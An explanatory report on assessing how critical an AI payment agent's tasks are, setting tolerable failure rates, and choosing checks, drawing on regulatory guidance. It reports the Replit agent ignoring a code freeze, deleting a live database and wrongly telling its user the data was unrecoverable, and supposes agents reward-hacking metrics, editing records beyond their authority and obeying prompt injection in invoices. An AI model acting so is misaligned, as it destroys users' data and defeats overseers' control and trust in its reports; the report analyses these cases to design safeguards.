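# Critical tasks for AI agents in finance, law and safety: assessing impact, setting acceptable risk, and choosing redundancy and validation

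## What makes an AI agent's task critical

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out through tools, such as a payment system or a document store. A chatbot only returns text, whereas an agent asked to pay this month's suppliers opens the invoices, looks up the matching orders and sends instructions to the bank. Organisations now use agents to pay bills, draft court filings and plan dangerous work. They have to decide how much checking that work needs, which depends mostly on what would happen if the agent failed.

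The word "agent" is not sharply defined. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a June consultation report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes agents as autonomous systems that plan, reason and pursue complex goals independently. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, a Reuters report on the final guidance of 15 October 2026, describes them more loosely as planning and executing tasks with limited human oversight. To judge harm, it is enough to ask whether the system can change anything outside the conversation.

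A task here is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as paying one invoice. A process is the chain of tasks around it, together with the people and systems that come before and after. In purchasing, the chain consists of the order, the delivery, the invoice, the payment and the entry in the books. The criticality of a task in a given process is how much harm follows if the agent does the task wrongly, late or not at all.

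### Criticality belongs to the task

The same model can sort a company's incoming mail and release its payments. A sorting mistake puts a newsletter in the wrong folder, while a payment mistake sends money to a stranger who may not return it. A benchmark score or a vendor's safety report describes the model, so neither can show how critical each task is.

The name of a task also does not determine whether it is critical. Sorting mail is harmless in most offices, but if the mailbox also receives legal claims with a reply deadline, the company can lose its chance to defend itself when a claim sits in the wrong folder for a month. If a clerk checks every folder each evening, the same mistake takes a few minutes to fix.

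An article on Mondaq, a site for professional commentary, roughly sorts agents by complexity and consequence. Complexity is roughly how hard it is for a person to understand what the agent is doing in time to act on it. Ranked by consequence, personal agents in mailboxes and file servers are near the bottom, because people can usually recover from their mistakes, even if that takes an awkward apology. Payments, actions in the physical world and regulated advice are at the top. This is one practitioner's rule of thumb, not a measurement, but it rightly emphasizes whether anyone can undo the damage.

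Financial regulators often refer to the materiality of an AI use, meaning how important it is to the organisation's viability, critical operations and legal duties. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) ties the strength of controls partly to materiality, and suggests more robust practices where a firm uses AI in its "critical (or material) functions". However, FStech's *FSB urges financial institutions to impose strict controls on AI deployment* quotes a warning in the FSB's draft that an agent on a low-materiality task may still have access to IT systems or a great deal of sensitive data. For example, an agent that only sorts mail might have permission to delete the whole archive. Assessors therefore have to consider everything the agent's permissions allow, not just its assigned task.

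### An agent that pays invoices

The numbers from here on are illustrative and describe a single company. It receives 50,000 supplier invoices a year, or about 200 on each of 250 working days, and wants an AI agent to pay them. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and the delivery record, checks the bank account against the supplier file and releases the payment. In the starting design, no person looks at a payment before the money leaves.

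That starting design deliberately leaves out safeguards. Inherent risk is the risk before anyone applies controls, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. A company that includes the safeguards it hopes to have from the start will find it hard to work out how much they must reduce the risk.

The harm also extends beyond the company's own account. A small supplier that waits two months for payment may struggle to pay wages, and a supplier that stops deliveries can halt production for customers who don't know the agent exists.

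### Four kinds of failure

People usually picture an agent's failure as a wrong action, such as paying the wrong amount, paying the wrong account or paying the same invoice twice. The Financial Stability Board attributes such errors to insufficient information and misaligned goals, among other causes, and notes that some appear only once the agent works in a live environment. It adds that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. For example, if a job needs 200 steps and the agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of an error-free run is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82%. Real steps are not independent, and an agent may correct some of its own mistakes, so the figure shows only how fast small error rates build up.

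A missing action is harder to find than a wrong one. Suppose an agent sets aside an invoice with a smudged order number and never pays it. Every payment it did make is correct, so an auditor who samples those payments will find nothing wrong. To find the omission, someone has to compare the payments with an independent list of what the company owed. Poorly chosen targets can make this worse. The Financial Stability Board lists reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut that scores well without meeting the goal, among the causes of agent errors. If the company rates its agent by the number of invoices closed, the agent could raise its score by closing a disputed invoice without paying it.

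An agent may also exceed its authority, even if the result is right. Suppose an agent may pay invoices but may not edit the supplier file. It finds a new account number in a supplier's email, updates the file and pays. If the email was genuine, the supplier gets its money and the books balance. The company has still lost a control, because the rule against editing the file is there to protect it from fraudulent emails. According to the Financial Stability Board, people may find it difficult or impossible to override or repair such unauthorised actions afterwards.

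Last, the work can stop without anyone noticing. The agent's password for the invoice mailbox expires, so the agent finds no new mail and reports that it has nothing to do. After five working days, 1,000 invoices are waiting. No payment is wrong, so a dashboard that counts errors shows zero, as it would in a perfect week. The company therefore needs an alarm for too little activity as well as for errors.

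The consultation report's list of agentic risks includes erroneous and unauthorised actions, but not an agent failing to do something or silently stopping. The report covers outages separately, under dependence on outside suppliers. A company that used the list as its checklist would probably forget to test for omissions.

| Kind of failure | In the payment example | What brings it to light |
|---|---|---|
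| Wrong action | The agent pays one invoice twice | A check of the payments made |
| Missing action | One invoice stays unpaid | A comparison with the list of debts |
| Action beyond authority | The agent edits the supplier file | A log of changes and permissions |
| Unnoticed stop | No invoice moves for a week | An alarm for too few payments |

### When software acts instead of advising

When a model only drafts a payment list, somebody has to read the list and type it into the bank's system. That person can catch a mistake before it takes effect, although the step wasn't designed as a safeguard and tired people do it badly. Once the agent holds the bank credentials, its output takes effect whether or not anyone has read it, and the first person to notice a mistake may be a supplier who was not paid.

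The Financial Stability Board calls real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical at scale and says that effective detection may in some cases need another AI system. A determined clerk could perhaps keep up with an agent that processes 200 invoices a day, but not with one that processes 200 an hour and takes a dozen steps for each.

The other change is that an agent repeats its errors. A clerk's misreading usually affects one invoice, but an agent that has started to misread a certain field will keep doing so until someone intervenes. Suppose the company's AI provider updates the underlying model, which the Financial Stability Board notes can happen without adequate notice, and the agent now takes the total before tax as the amount due. Within ten working days it has underpaid about 2,000 invoices. A random error rate of 0.5% would produce 250 bad payments in a whole year,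 spread over many suppliers and easy to correct one at a time. An average rate doesn't show whether errors are scattered or clustered, and clustered errors are the ones that can exhaust a company's cash or its suppliers' patience.

Ordinary software has paid bills without human review for decades, but AI agents add two risks. The first is that a passed test is weaker evidence about the next run. The Mondaq article argues that conventional software is deterministic and stays predictable once tested, whereas generative AI is probabilistic and can give different outputs for identical inputs. The second is that an agent chooses its own route to the goal, which may involve systems its designers never considered. This only partly sets agents apart, because conventional software can also repeat errors at speed. In 2012, a faulty trading system cost the broker Knight Capital hundreds of millions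 of dollars in under an hour.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent took such a route on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had spent nine days building an application with it. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent then deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin disclosed the loss on 18 July in a post that The Stack reproduces.

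He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code or the live systems. According to the SaaStr account, there were eleven separate warnings in capital letters, though only the user has reported that count. The agent kept making changes anyway, and ran destructive commands when some database queries came back empty. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and called this "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

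Fortune reported that the agent afterwards confessed to having panicked and ignored its instructions. A model can generate such a confession without any access to the causes of its earlier behaviour, so it is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, but he did restore it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* explains that the platform saves snapshots of the whole project, including connected databases. SaaStr speaks of lying and concealment, but it also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which is enough to explain the false statement about recovery. Whatever the cause, the loss would have been permanent if the user had believed the agent.

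The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. The platform still let the agent write to the database during the freeze, and SaaStr states that enforcing a real freeze was "simply impossible" within Replit's architecture. Development work and live data also shared a single database, which Lemkin had not realised. An instruction like this is only an input to the model, so it makes the forbidden action less likely, perhaps much less likely, but still possible. A limit can instead be enforced outside the model. If the agent's database account has read-only permission, a command to delete fails regardless of why the agent issued it.

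Most of Replit's fixes were enforced controls. Masad announced that development and live databases would be separated automatically, and Replit's current documentation says a published application has its own production database. NDTV's *AI Tool Deletes Startup's Code, Then Covers It Up. CEO Issues Apology* also reports his assurance that users can restore a backup with one click. He promised a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan without touching the code, and Replit added Plan mode seven weeks after Lemkin's post, according to its changelog entry *September 5, 2025* (2025). SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

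If the same model had run the same commands against a separate test database, it would have done almost no harm. The task was critical because the agent was connected to live data. The snapshots kept the harm small.

The payment agent's designers face the same choice. They can instruct it never to pay more than €10,000 without asking (again an illustrative figure), or they can have the bank reject any larger payment that carries the agent's credentials alone. The instruction is worth including because it will prevent most attempts, but only the bank's limit still works when the agent misreads the instruction. The final guidance of October 2026 supports this reasoning. CNA reports that it dropped the draft's advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now tells firms that agents "do not reason like humans". Managers therefore can't rely on an agent to obey a prohibition repeated eleven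 times, as they usually could with an employee.

### The order of the work

Replit separated the databases only after the deletion, and some financial firms have also added safeguards too late. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* summarises examples that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published on 19 October 2026. They include firms that deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise them, and governance added later left gaps in accountability. Following the steps below in order avoids this for a critical task, because each step supplies what the next one needs.

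1. Assess the impact. The company works out what each kind of failure would cost it and others, and places the task in a tier, a class of tasks that must meet the same requirements.
2. Set the acceptable risk. The board decides how much risk it will bear, which is its risk appetite, and the company turns that into a tolerable failure rate: the share of actions that may go wrong and take effect. For the payment agent, one in 1,000 would mean 50 bad payments a year and one in 10,000 would mean five.
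3. Test. Validation is the gathering of evidence, before and during deployment, that the agent does what its real use requires. Without a rate from the second step, nobody can say whether a test result is good enough.
4. Add redundancy, a second means of catching or surviving a failure when the first means fails. The gap between the tested rate and the tolerable one determines how much of it the company has to buy.
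5. Place the approval points, at which the agent must stop until a person authorises the action. They come last because human attention is scarce, and 200 requests a day would soon wear it out.

The company will go through the list more than once. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the final guidance on how agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. If the payment agent later receives permission to edit the supplier file, the old assessment no longer covers its task, and the company has to repeat the assessment, starting with the impact.

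## Assessing what an agent's failure would do to the organisation

The payment agent's job mixes harmless actions, such as opening an invoice, with dangerous ones, such as sending the bank a payment file, which moves money the company may never recover. An assessor who gives the whole job one grade will put either too many controls on the harmless actions or too few on the dangerous ones. The first step is therefore to split the job into actions at each point where the agent calls a tool or passes on a result, because the company can log those points and later add checks there. This gives eight actions for the payment agent: collecting the mail, reading the invoice, finding the order, finding the delivery record, checking the account number, releasing the payments, writing the entry in the books and, if the company allows it, changing supplier records.

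The second step is to list how each action can fail, using the four kinds of failure described earlier. When the agent reads an invoice, it can take the wrong total (a wrong action) or skip the second page (a missing action). It can go beyond its authority by obeying an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in the document, an attack known as prompt injection. It can also stop reading invoices after the file format changes. Eight actions and four kinds of failure give 32 questions, most of which have short answers.

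The third step, tracing who and what depends on the action, takes longer. The assessor follows each output to everyone who uses it and asks what they would do if it were wrong or failed to arrive for an hour, a day or a week. Stopping a payment run for a day causes no trouble in the middle of the month, but on the day a tax payment is due it leaves the company owing a penalty. No published list can replace this step. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, distinguish a failure mode (the mechanism by which a system fails) from a risk, which also includes probability and consequences. They deliberately leave out impact because it depends too heavily on the particular deployment.

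The assessor then gives each action five scores, which cover most of what matters. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a hospital or a law firm would set different ones.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of one error | Under €1,000 | €1,000 to €100,000 | More, or an injury, or a breach of law |
| Reversibility | The company can undo it alone | Others must cooperate | Nobody can count on undoing it |
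| Reach | One team | Other departments | People outside the organisation |
| Speed of spread | One item at a time | Dozens of items a day | Hundreds of items a day, or all at once |
| Time to detection | Same day | Within a week | Later, or only after a complaint |

The scores describe inherent risk, so they exclude the effect of checks the company plans to add. They should reflect the worst plausible error, because an average would hide the event the company is worried about. If nobody knows how long an error would go unnoticed, the detection score is 3. It also helps to have someone who runs the process and someone who receives its results score separately, since a purchasing clerk and an unpaid supplier, for example, will judge severity differently.

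### Why nobody should multiply the scores

Engineers use a similar table in failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military set down as a procedure in 1949. Each row describes one way a part can fail, with its cause, its effect and the existing means of detecting it. In the common version, a team scores each row from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection (how hard it is to catch). The team then multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the highest numbers first.

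The table is worth copying, but multiplying the scores is a mistake. They are ordinal, which means they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. Suppose the company used five-point scales. Accepting a fraudster's bank account might score 5 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detection, giving 15. Paying a supplier late might score 2, 4 and 2, giving 16, so late payment would rank higher. But if the fraud costs €1 million and happens once in ten years, it costs an average of €100,000 a year, while weekly late payments costing €500 each come to €26,000 a year.

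The ranking even depends on how the team numbers the levels. If the five severity levels are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, their order stays the same, but the fraud now scores 48 while the late payment still scores 16. The car industry has moved away from the product for reasons like this. In 2019 the American and German industry bodies AIAG and VDA replaced it in their joint handbook with a lookup table that puts severity first.

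### Tiers for three of the agent's actions

A short rule can turn the five scores into a tier without arithmetic. An action is in the high tier if it scores 3 for severity and 3 on at least one other measure, and in the low tier if it scores 1 for severity and 3 on no more than one other measure. Everything else is medium. Renumbering the levels would not change any action's tier, because the rule depends only on which level the action has reached on each measure. The thresholds remain a matter of judgement, and an error costing €99,000 is hardly milder than one costing €101,000.

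For the example, assume that an average invoice is for €2,400, of which €400 is tax (both figures illustrative).

| Action | Severity | Reversibility | Reach | Speed | Detection | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an invoice | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Medium |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | High |
| Releasing a day's batch | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | High |

An error in reading invoices can do serious damage if it is repeated. After the faulty update described earlier, the agent leaves out the tax on every invoice, and the company may hear of it only when reminders arrive weeks later. The 2,000 underpayments of the first ten working days come to €800,000, and someone has to find and correct each one. Most people would put reading in the low tier because they would think of a single misread total, which costs one supplier €400 and which the company can put right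 as soon as it knows.

A change of bank details can cause a large loss even though it affects only one supplier at a time, unlike a batch of 200 payments. If the new account belongs to a fraudster, every later payment to that supplier goes there. A large supplier might be due €300,000 a month, and it will complain only when its money is overdue. By then the fraudster has probably moved the money. The company should score this impact before it decides whether to let the agent change bank details at all.

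Releasing the same batch twice sends out €480,000 that the company does not owe. The bank balance shows the error the same day, and honest suppliers will return the money or credit it against the next invoice. This action therefore scores better than the bank details on two of the five counts. It still belongs in the same tier, because a company short of cash could fail to pay wages while it waits for refunds.

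The tier determines which requirements apply, starting with the tolerable failure rate set in the next step. CNA reports that the Financial Stability Board's final guidance describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. Tiers let a company decide which uses are higher-risk before anything goes wrong.

### Materiality and risk

A company with a hundred agents will want a quick way to pick out the ones worth this effort, but selecting them by importance to the business would miss agents that matter little and could still do serious damage. The Financial Stability Board therefore distinguishes materiality, which depends on how much the organisation needs the work, from risk, which depends on what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The board's warning about access, quoted by FStech, applies to the mail-sorting agent. A company could manage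 without the agent for a month, but with permission to delete the archive, the agent could destroy ten years of correspondence in an afternoon.

An agent can also do work the company cannot do without, yet have little power to cause damage. One example is an agent with read-only access that prepares the list of payments for a clerk to enter, as long as the clerk really reads the list. Here the assessor should worry mainly that the agent will be unavailable when nobody remembers how to prepare the list by hand.

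A firm that assesses materiality first, and examines risk only where materiality is high, would never examine the mail agent's risk. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report could be misread as allowing this approach. It permits lighter treatment of "less material, lower risk or less complex use cases", and the "or" could be taken to mean that meeting any one of the three criteria is enough. The report's warning about access counts against that reading. It is safer to assess both materiality and risk for every agent and apply the stricter result.

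An agent that performs several actions should get the highest tier of any action its credentials allow, even if that action isn't part of its job. If one agent's credentials allow both reading and paying, the whole agent is in the high tier. The company can keep the reading in the medium tier by giving it to a separate agent that has no access to the bank or the supplier file, although reading mistakes will still affect the payments.

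### The criteria Singapore uses

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, uses different criteria. Its statement on draft guidelines, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), asks financial firms to assess the materiality of each AI use by impact, complexity and reliance. Impact roughly corresponds to severity and reach in the scheme above. Reliance is how far the firm lets the AI determine the outcome without a person or another method to fall back on. Complexity has no counterpart among the five scores because it affects the likelihood of a failure rather than its consequences. A system that is hard to understand is more likely to fail in ways nobody tested, but a payment to the wrong account costs the same however complicated the system that sent it. MAS therefore includes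 some of the likelihood of failure in its measure of importance, while the Financial Stability Board keeps the two separate.

MAS published its final guidelines in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, the assessment should consider factors such as the potential consequences of poor performance and the autonomy granted to the system, which correspond to impact and reliance. The article doesn't mention complexity, but this is only weak evidence that MAS dropped it, since a newspaper summary leaves much out. In the article's examples, proofreading emails, summarising internal meeting notes and designing marketing material need only basic policies, so long as poor performance is unlikely to do material harm. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter scrutiny because they strongly affect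 customers.

In all these examples, AI produces a text or a decision, and none involves an agent with access to other systems. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS will consult firms again in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agentic AI. Singapore's government already has a separate Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, dated January 2026, which applies beyond finance. Its criteria include how much error the use can tolerate, whether the agent's actions are reversible, how autonomous the agent is, and which data and systems it can access.

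For an agent that acts, reversibility and access are more useful questions than impact and reliance. The agentic framework lists both separately, while an assessor using the MAS headings has to remember to ask about them. For the change of bank details, the assessor would probably reach the right grade either way, because impact and reliance would both be high. For the mail agent, both look low until somebody asks about access. A financial firm in Singapore can add the two questions and still meet the supervisor's expectations. It should also ask how long an error would go unnoticed, which none of the criteria named here covers directly.

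### Criticality in 250,000 conversations

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much critical work people already give to AI. They used 249,834 conversations held between 25 April and 9 May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. The Stanford researchers wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic ran them through a tool that returns only grouped results, so nobody outside the company sees individual conversations. A language model judged whether each task was reversible, who besides the user would see the result, and how large the financial, legal or safety impact could be. It had to cite evidence from the transcript before assigning the conversation to one of four classes.

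Of the conversations, 34% contained no task that anyone could act on. Among the rest, 20% were ephemeral, meaning private and fully reversible, and 24% were operational, with moderate stakes inside a team. The remaining 56% fell into the two highest classes. Consequential tasks (44%) affected outsiders, were hard to undo or carried a large internal cost, while high-stakes tasks (12%) were those where an error would have severe consequences.

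Legal and financial guidance ranked highest, with about 24% of its conversations in the high-stakes class, twice the overall share. The study also gives each field an index, the average class on a scale from 0 to 3. Legal and financial guidance has an index of 2.14, software development 1.37 and academic coursework 1.06. The index is convenient for ranking fields, but the shares in each class are safer to use, because averaging ordinal classes treats the step from ephemeral to operational as equal to the step from consequential to high-stakes.

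One limit on applying these figures to agents is that the data exclude Anthropic's agentic products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. In a chat, the user decides what to do with the answer. Users took more care as stakes rose, using the output unchanged in 21% of ephemeral conversations and 13% of high-stakes ones. The payment agent's output always takes effect unchanged. The study is good evidence that people use AI for serious work, but it doesn't measure how often they let AI finish that work alone.

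The other limit is how the researchers checked the labels. For each attribute, they labelled ten conversations by hand and compared their labels with the model's, which at first agreed only 56% of the time. They then rewrote the instructions until the model got all ten right, a result that is close to guaranteed if one keeps correcting against the same examples. Even ten correct answers on fresh conversations would have been compatible with an error rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. A further trial on 10,000 conversations showed that the labels spread well over the classes, but random labels would do so too. The big contrasts between fields may well hold up under better checking, but the exact 12% figure may not. An organisation that wants an AI model to sort its own tasks into tiers should test it on tasks that nobody used to write the instructions.

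### Putting a figure on the loss

Tiers put actions in order, but they cannot show whether a €50,000 control is worth buying. For that the company needs real quantities. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, split the expected loss from one decision into three factors:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm, given the degree of automation A. E[S | H] is the average size of the harm when harm occurs. The loss is zero when there is no harm, so the expected loss equals the chance of harm times E[S | H]. If harm can only follow a failure, the chance of harm equals P(F) times P(H | F, A).

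Suppose, again for illustration, that the payment agent gets 0.5% of invoices wrong and 80% of those errors take effect, while the bank rejects the rest because the account details don't match. If each error that takes effect costs €300 on average, the expected loss is 0.005 × 0.8 × €300, or €1.20 per invoice, which makes €60,000 a year on 50,000 invoices. A better model that halves the error rate saves €30,000 a year. A check that cuts the share of errors taking effect from 80% to 20% saves €45,000 without changing the model. Before drawing conclusions, the company should work out the same figure for the clerks the agent would replace, since they also make mistakes and are the relevant comparison.

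The split is helpful because people tend to discuss an agent's accuracy and forget the middle factor, which the company controls directly. Srivastava and Sah also argue that high automation should shift spending from testing the model to oversight, because reducing a high chance of spread brings a higher return. Their equation doesn't establish that. Halving either factor halves the product, whatever the values, so the company should spend the money on whichever factor is cheaper to halve. Oversight is often the cheaper option for an agent that has none, but the company has to check the costs.

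The formula also rests on assumptions that the payment agent breaks, some of them badly.

The calculation counts harm only when the system carries out a wrong output. If the agent never pays an invoice, or sits idle for a week because its password has expired, there is no output to count. Unless the company treats "did nothing" as an output, the calculation omits two of the four kinds of failure.

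The failure rate must not depend on the degree of automation, but Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that it may, for instance because highly automated systems get more testing or handle more unusual cases. Agents with more freedom also tend to be given longer jobs, which have more steps where something can go wrong.

In calculating how loss grows with automation, the paper also assumes that the size of the harm does not depend on automation, though its stated assumption covers only the failure rate. The assumption about harm is the hardest to accept, because the paper counts slow detection as part of automation, and slow detection increases the harm. An agent that misreads totals for ten days does ten times the damage of one that somebody stops on the first evening.

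The measure of automation also has a problem. It takes the highest of three scores, which rate who decides, how hard it is to override the system and how slowly anyone detects a failure. An agent that decides alone already scores the maximum of 1, so faster detection or an emergency stop can't lower its score, although the paper recommends both to keep failures from doing harm. A company that uses the formula should leave the automation score aside and estimate the middle factor from its own logs, by counting how many wrong actions took effect. The paper offers proofs and uses the Knight Capital loss as an illustration. It describes how researchers could measure the effect of automation but doesn't report any measurements.

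Like an average error rate, expected loss doesn't show whether failures are clustered. One faulty update every eight years that spoils 2,000 payments has the same expected loss as 250 scattered bad payments every year. Two clerks can handle the scattered errors, but the faulty update might close the company. An organisation can therefore use expected loss to help compare the costs of controls, but should never use it to justify moving an action to a lower tier.

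### Failures that pass from agent to agent

So far the payment agent has worked alone, but many companies will use it alongside other agents, and one agent's error can then spread to the others. Suppose an agent that registers new suppliers copies the account number from a forged invoice into the supplier file. The payment agent compares the invoice with the file, as it should, finds that the numbers match, and pays. A bookkeeping agent records the debt as settled. When the real supplier writes to ask for its money, a correspondence agent checks the books and replies that the company has paid.

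Only the first agent made a mistake. The later agents worked correctly on the information they had, but each made the error harder to find because the company's records now agree with one another. The company has to correct the file, the payment and the books, and repair its relationship with the supplier. An assessment of the payment agent alone would miss all of this.

Reid and colleagues call such chains cascading reliability failures and list them among six ways in which groups of agents fail. Two of the others make cascades worse. Agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs, so a second agent may misread the same invoice as the first. Agents can also reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".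 Their guide covers only agents under one organisation's control. It therefore excludes cases such as a supplier's invoicing agent negotiating with the company's payment agent, where the company can't inspect the supplier's agent.

Regulators have so far said little about this subject. The Financial Stability Board noted in its draft that agents may interact in unanticipated ways. Ramasamy's *Response to Consultation* asked for much more on the risk that arises at hand-offs between agents. That is one respondent's opinion, but the supplier example supports it, because each agent could have passed its own assessment.

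The assessor extends the third step of the procedure. For every output of an agent, the map should show which other agents use it and where along the chain information arrives from a source the first agent could not have influenced. A phone call to the supplier on a number from an old contract counts as such a source, but a supplier file that an agent can write to does not. If an action's output passes through several agents before independent information arrives, the action should get a 3 for time to detection, however harmless it looks. Under the tier rule, that score can lift the action out of the low tier if it already has a 3 for reach or speed.

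### When to assess again

The Financial Stability Board expects firms to assess materiality and risk when a use begins and again afterwards. A yearly review catches slow changes, such as a gradual rise in payment volume, but comes too late for most others. The company should write down which events require an immediate reassessment and which scores they affect.

| Event | What to look at again |
|---|---|
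| The agent receives a new tool or permission | The list of actions, then all five scores |
| The provider changes the model, or someone rewrites the agent's instructions | The ways each action can fail |
| Another agent or department starts to use the output | Reach and time to detection |
| The company raises a payment limit or adds a large supplier | Severity |
| A person who used to look at the output leaves or changes jobs | Time to detection |
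| An error gets through, or nearly does | Whichever scores the event proved wrong |

A person leaving is the easiest event to miss, because nothing in the system changes. For example, a clerk who checked every mail folder each evening may never have appeared in any description of the controls. After she retires, a sorting mistake by the agent that used to last a day at most can last a month.

Somebody must also be able to notice the event. The inventory of AI uses that MAS expects from financial firms helps if it is more than a list of names. The Straits Times reports that it should record the approved modes of use and the people accountable. The payment agent's entry would list its permissions and model version, the agents and departments that use its output, and the tier of each action. The IT department can then refuse a new permission until the accountable person named in the entry has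 repeated the scoring.

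## Setting the acceptable level of risk

Tiers rank the payment agent's actions by the harm they could do, but do not specify how often each action may go wrong. The company has to choose a rate above zero, because no payment process is free of errors, with or without AI, and every extra check costs money and delays honest suppliers. It also has to justify that rate with reasons that a supplier or an auditor could accept.

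### When a check pays for itself

Suppose the agent gets 2% of its payments wrong, and a check that costs €1 per payment catches 90% of those errors. All figures for the payment agent are illustrative, and this error rate is deliberately worse than the 0.5% used earlier. The check stops 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 errors per payment, so the company spends €1 ÷ 0.018, or about €56, for each error it stops. The check saves money if an error costs more than that.

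Catching an error costs €56 however much damage it would have done, which is the basic argument for controlling critical tasks more tightly. If an error costs €20, the company loses money by checking. If it costs €2,000, each euro spent on the check prevents €36 of losses. A critical task can also justify a second check. If this also costs €1, it has to work with an error rate of only 0.2%. Assuming it catches 90% of the errors the first check missed, which the company can't take for granted, it pays for itself when an error would cost more than about €556.

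False alarms raise these thresholds. If the first check also stops 1% of correct payments, and releasing each one costs €5 of a clerk's time, the threshold rises only from €56 to €58. If the check stops 20% of correct payments, the threshold nearly doubles, to €110.

Srivastava and Sah give a general version of the argument. They add the costs of running and overseeing the process to the expected loss, then find the degree of automation with the lowest total. That degree falls when errors are more severe or more frequent, and when oversight is cheaper. Their proof requires costs to change smoothly with automation, although their own scale has only three steps (a person decides, a person approves, the system decides). The result for severity still holds, because a higher cost per error adds most to the options that let most errors through, so it can only move the choice towards tighter control.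 The argument assumes that the organisation wants the lowest average cost, which is the wrong goal for some losses.

### Where average cost is a poor guide

Suppose the company has €3 million in cash and faces a 1 in 200 chance each year of losing €10 million through its agent. The average loss is €50,000 a year, and a control that removes the risk costs €60,000, so on average cost alone the company should do without it. But the loss would bankrupt the company, leaving it unable to make up the loss with savings from good years, and the chance of this happening over 20 years is almost 10%. Average cost is even more misleading if the owners count only the €3 million they have to lose. The average loss then drops to €15,000 a year and the control looks even less worthwhile, because suppliers, lenders and employees would bear the rest.

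Irreversible harm causes a different problem. A company can recover a duplicate payment and correct the process, but no later saving makes up for a death or a permanent injury. The average also leaves out the value of waiting when harm is irreversible. A company that keeps a person in charge of an irreversible step for another year can still automate it later, with better evidence, but it cannot restore the only copy of its archive once an agent has deleted it.

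An average also doesn't show who bears the losses. If automation saves the company €150,000 in wages and late payments cost its suppliers €100,000, the total is positive, but the suppliers lose money and get none of the savings. Compensation can resolve most such cases if the company pays it promptly and without a lawsuit, but it can't help a small supplier that has already closed. The company should therefore count outsiders' losses in full and also limit how much any one of them can lose, for example by requiring that the agent delay no supplier's payment by more than ten working days.

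### From a loss budget to a failure rate

For frequent errors that the company can survive, the average is still the right place to start. Suppose the board accepts losses of €100,000 a year from wrong payments, and the finance department assumes that each one costs the company €2,000, most of an average invoice of €2,400. This is more cautious than the earlier figure of €300, which was an average that included many errors that honest suppliers help to correct.

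Tolerable failure rate = annual loss budget ÷ (loss per failure × actions per year)

With 50,000 invoices, this gives €100,000 ÷ (€2,000 × 50,000), or 1 in 1,000. The company can accept 50 wrong payments a year.

If 50 errors in 50,000 invoices are tolerable, an agent that errs on 1 invoice in 50 would make 1,000 errors, so its checks must catch at least 950 of them, or 95%. In general, the share of errors that checks must catch is 1 − (tolerable error rate ÷ agent's error rate). If a better model errs only 1 time in 100, checks that catch 90% are enough. If a new invoice format raises the error rate to 1 in 25, they must catch 97.5%.

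The assumed loss matters as much as the error rate. At €300 per wrong payment, the same budget would allow 333 errors, or about 1 in 150 payments, and checks that catch two thirds of the errors would be enough. A manager can avoid paying for a check by lowering the assumed loss, and few people will notice. Someone outside the project should therefore compare that figure with what past errors cost.

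Each action needs its own rate. Suppose the company handles 500 changes to suppliers' bank details a year and a fraudulent change costs €300,000. A budget of €30,000 a year for this risk allows one such fraud every ten years, or 1 in 5,000 changes. Unpaid invoices and stoppages also need allowances, since the €100,000 covers only payments that went wrong.

### A separate limit for one event

Because this target is an average, an agent can meet it even if its errors are clustered. An agent that makes no mistakes for 99 years and then repeats one error on 5,000 payments has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 over the century, which meets the target. The company still loses €10 million in 25 working days.

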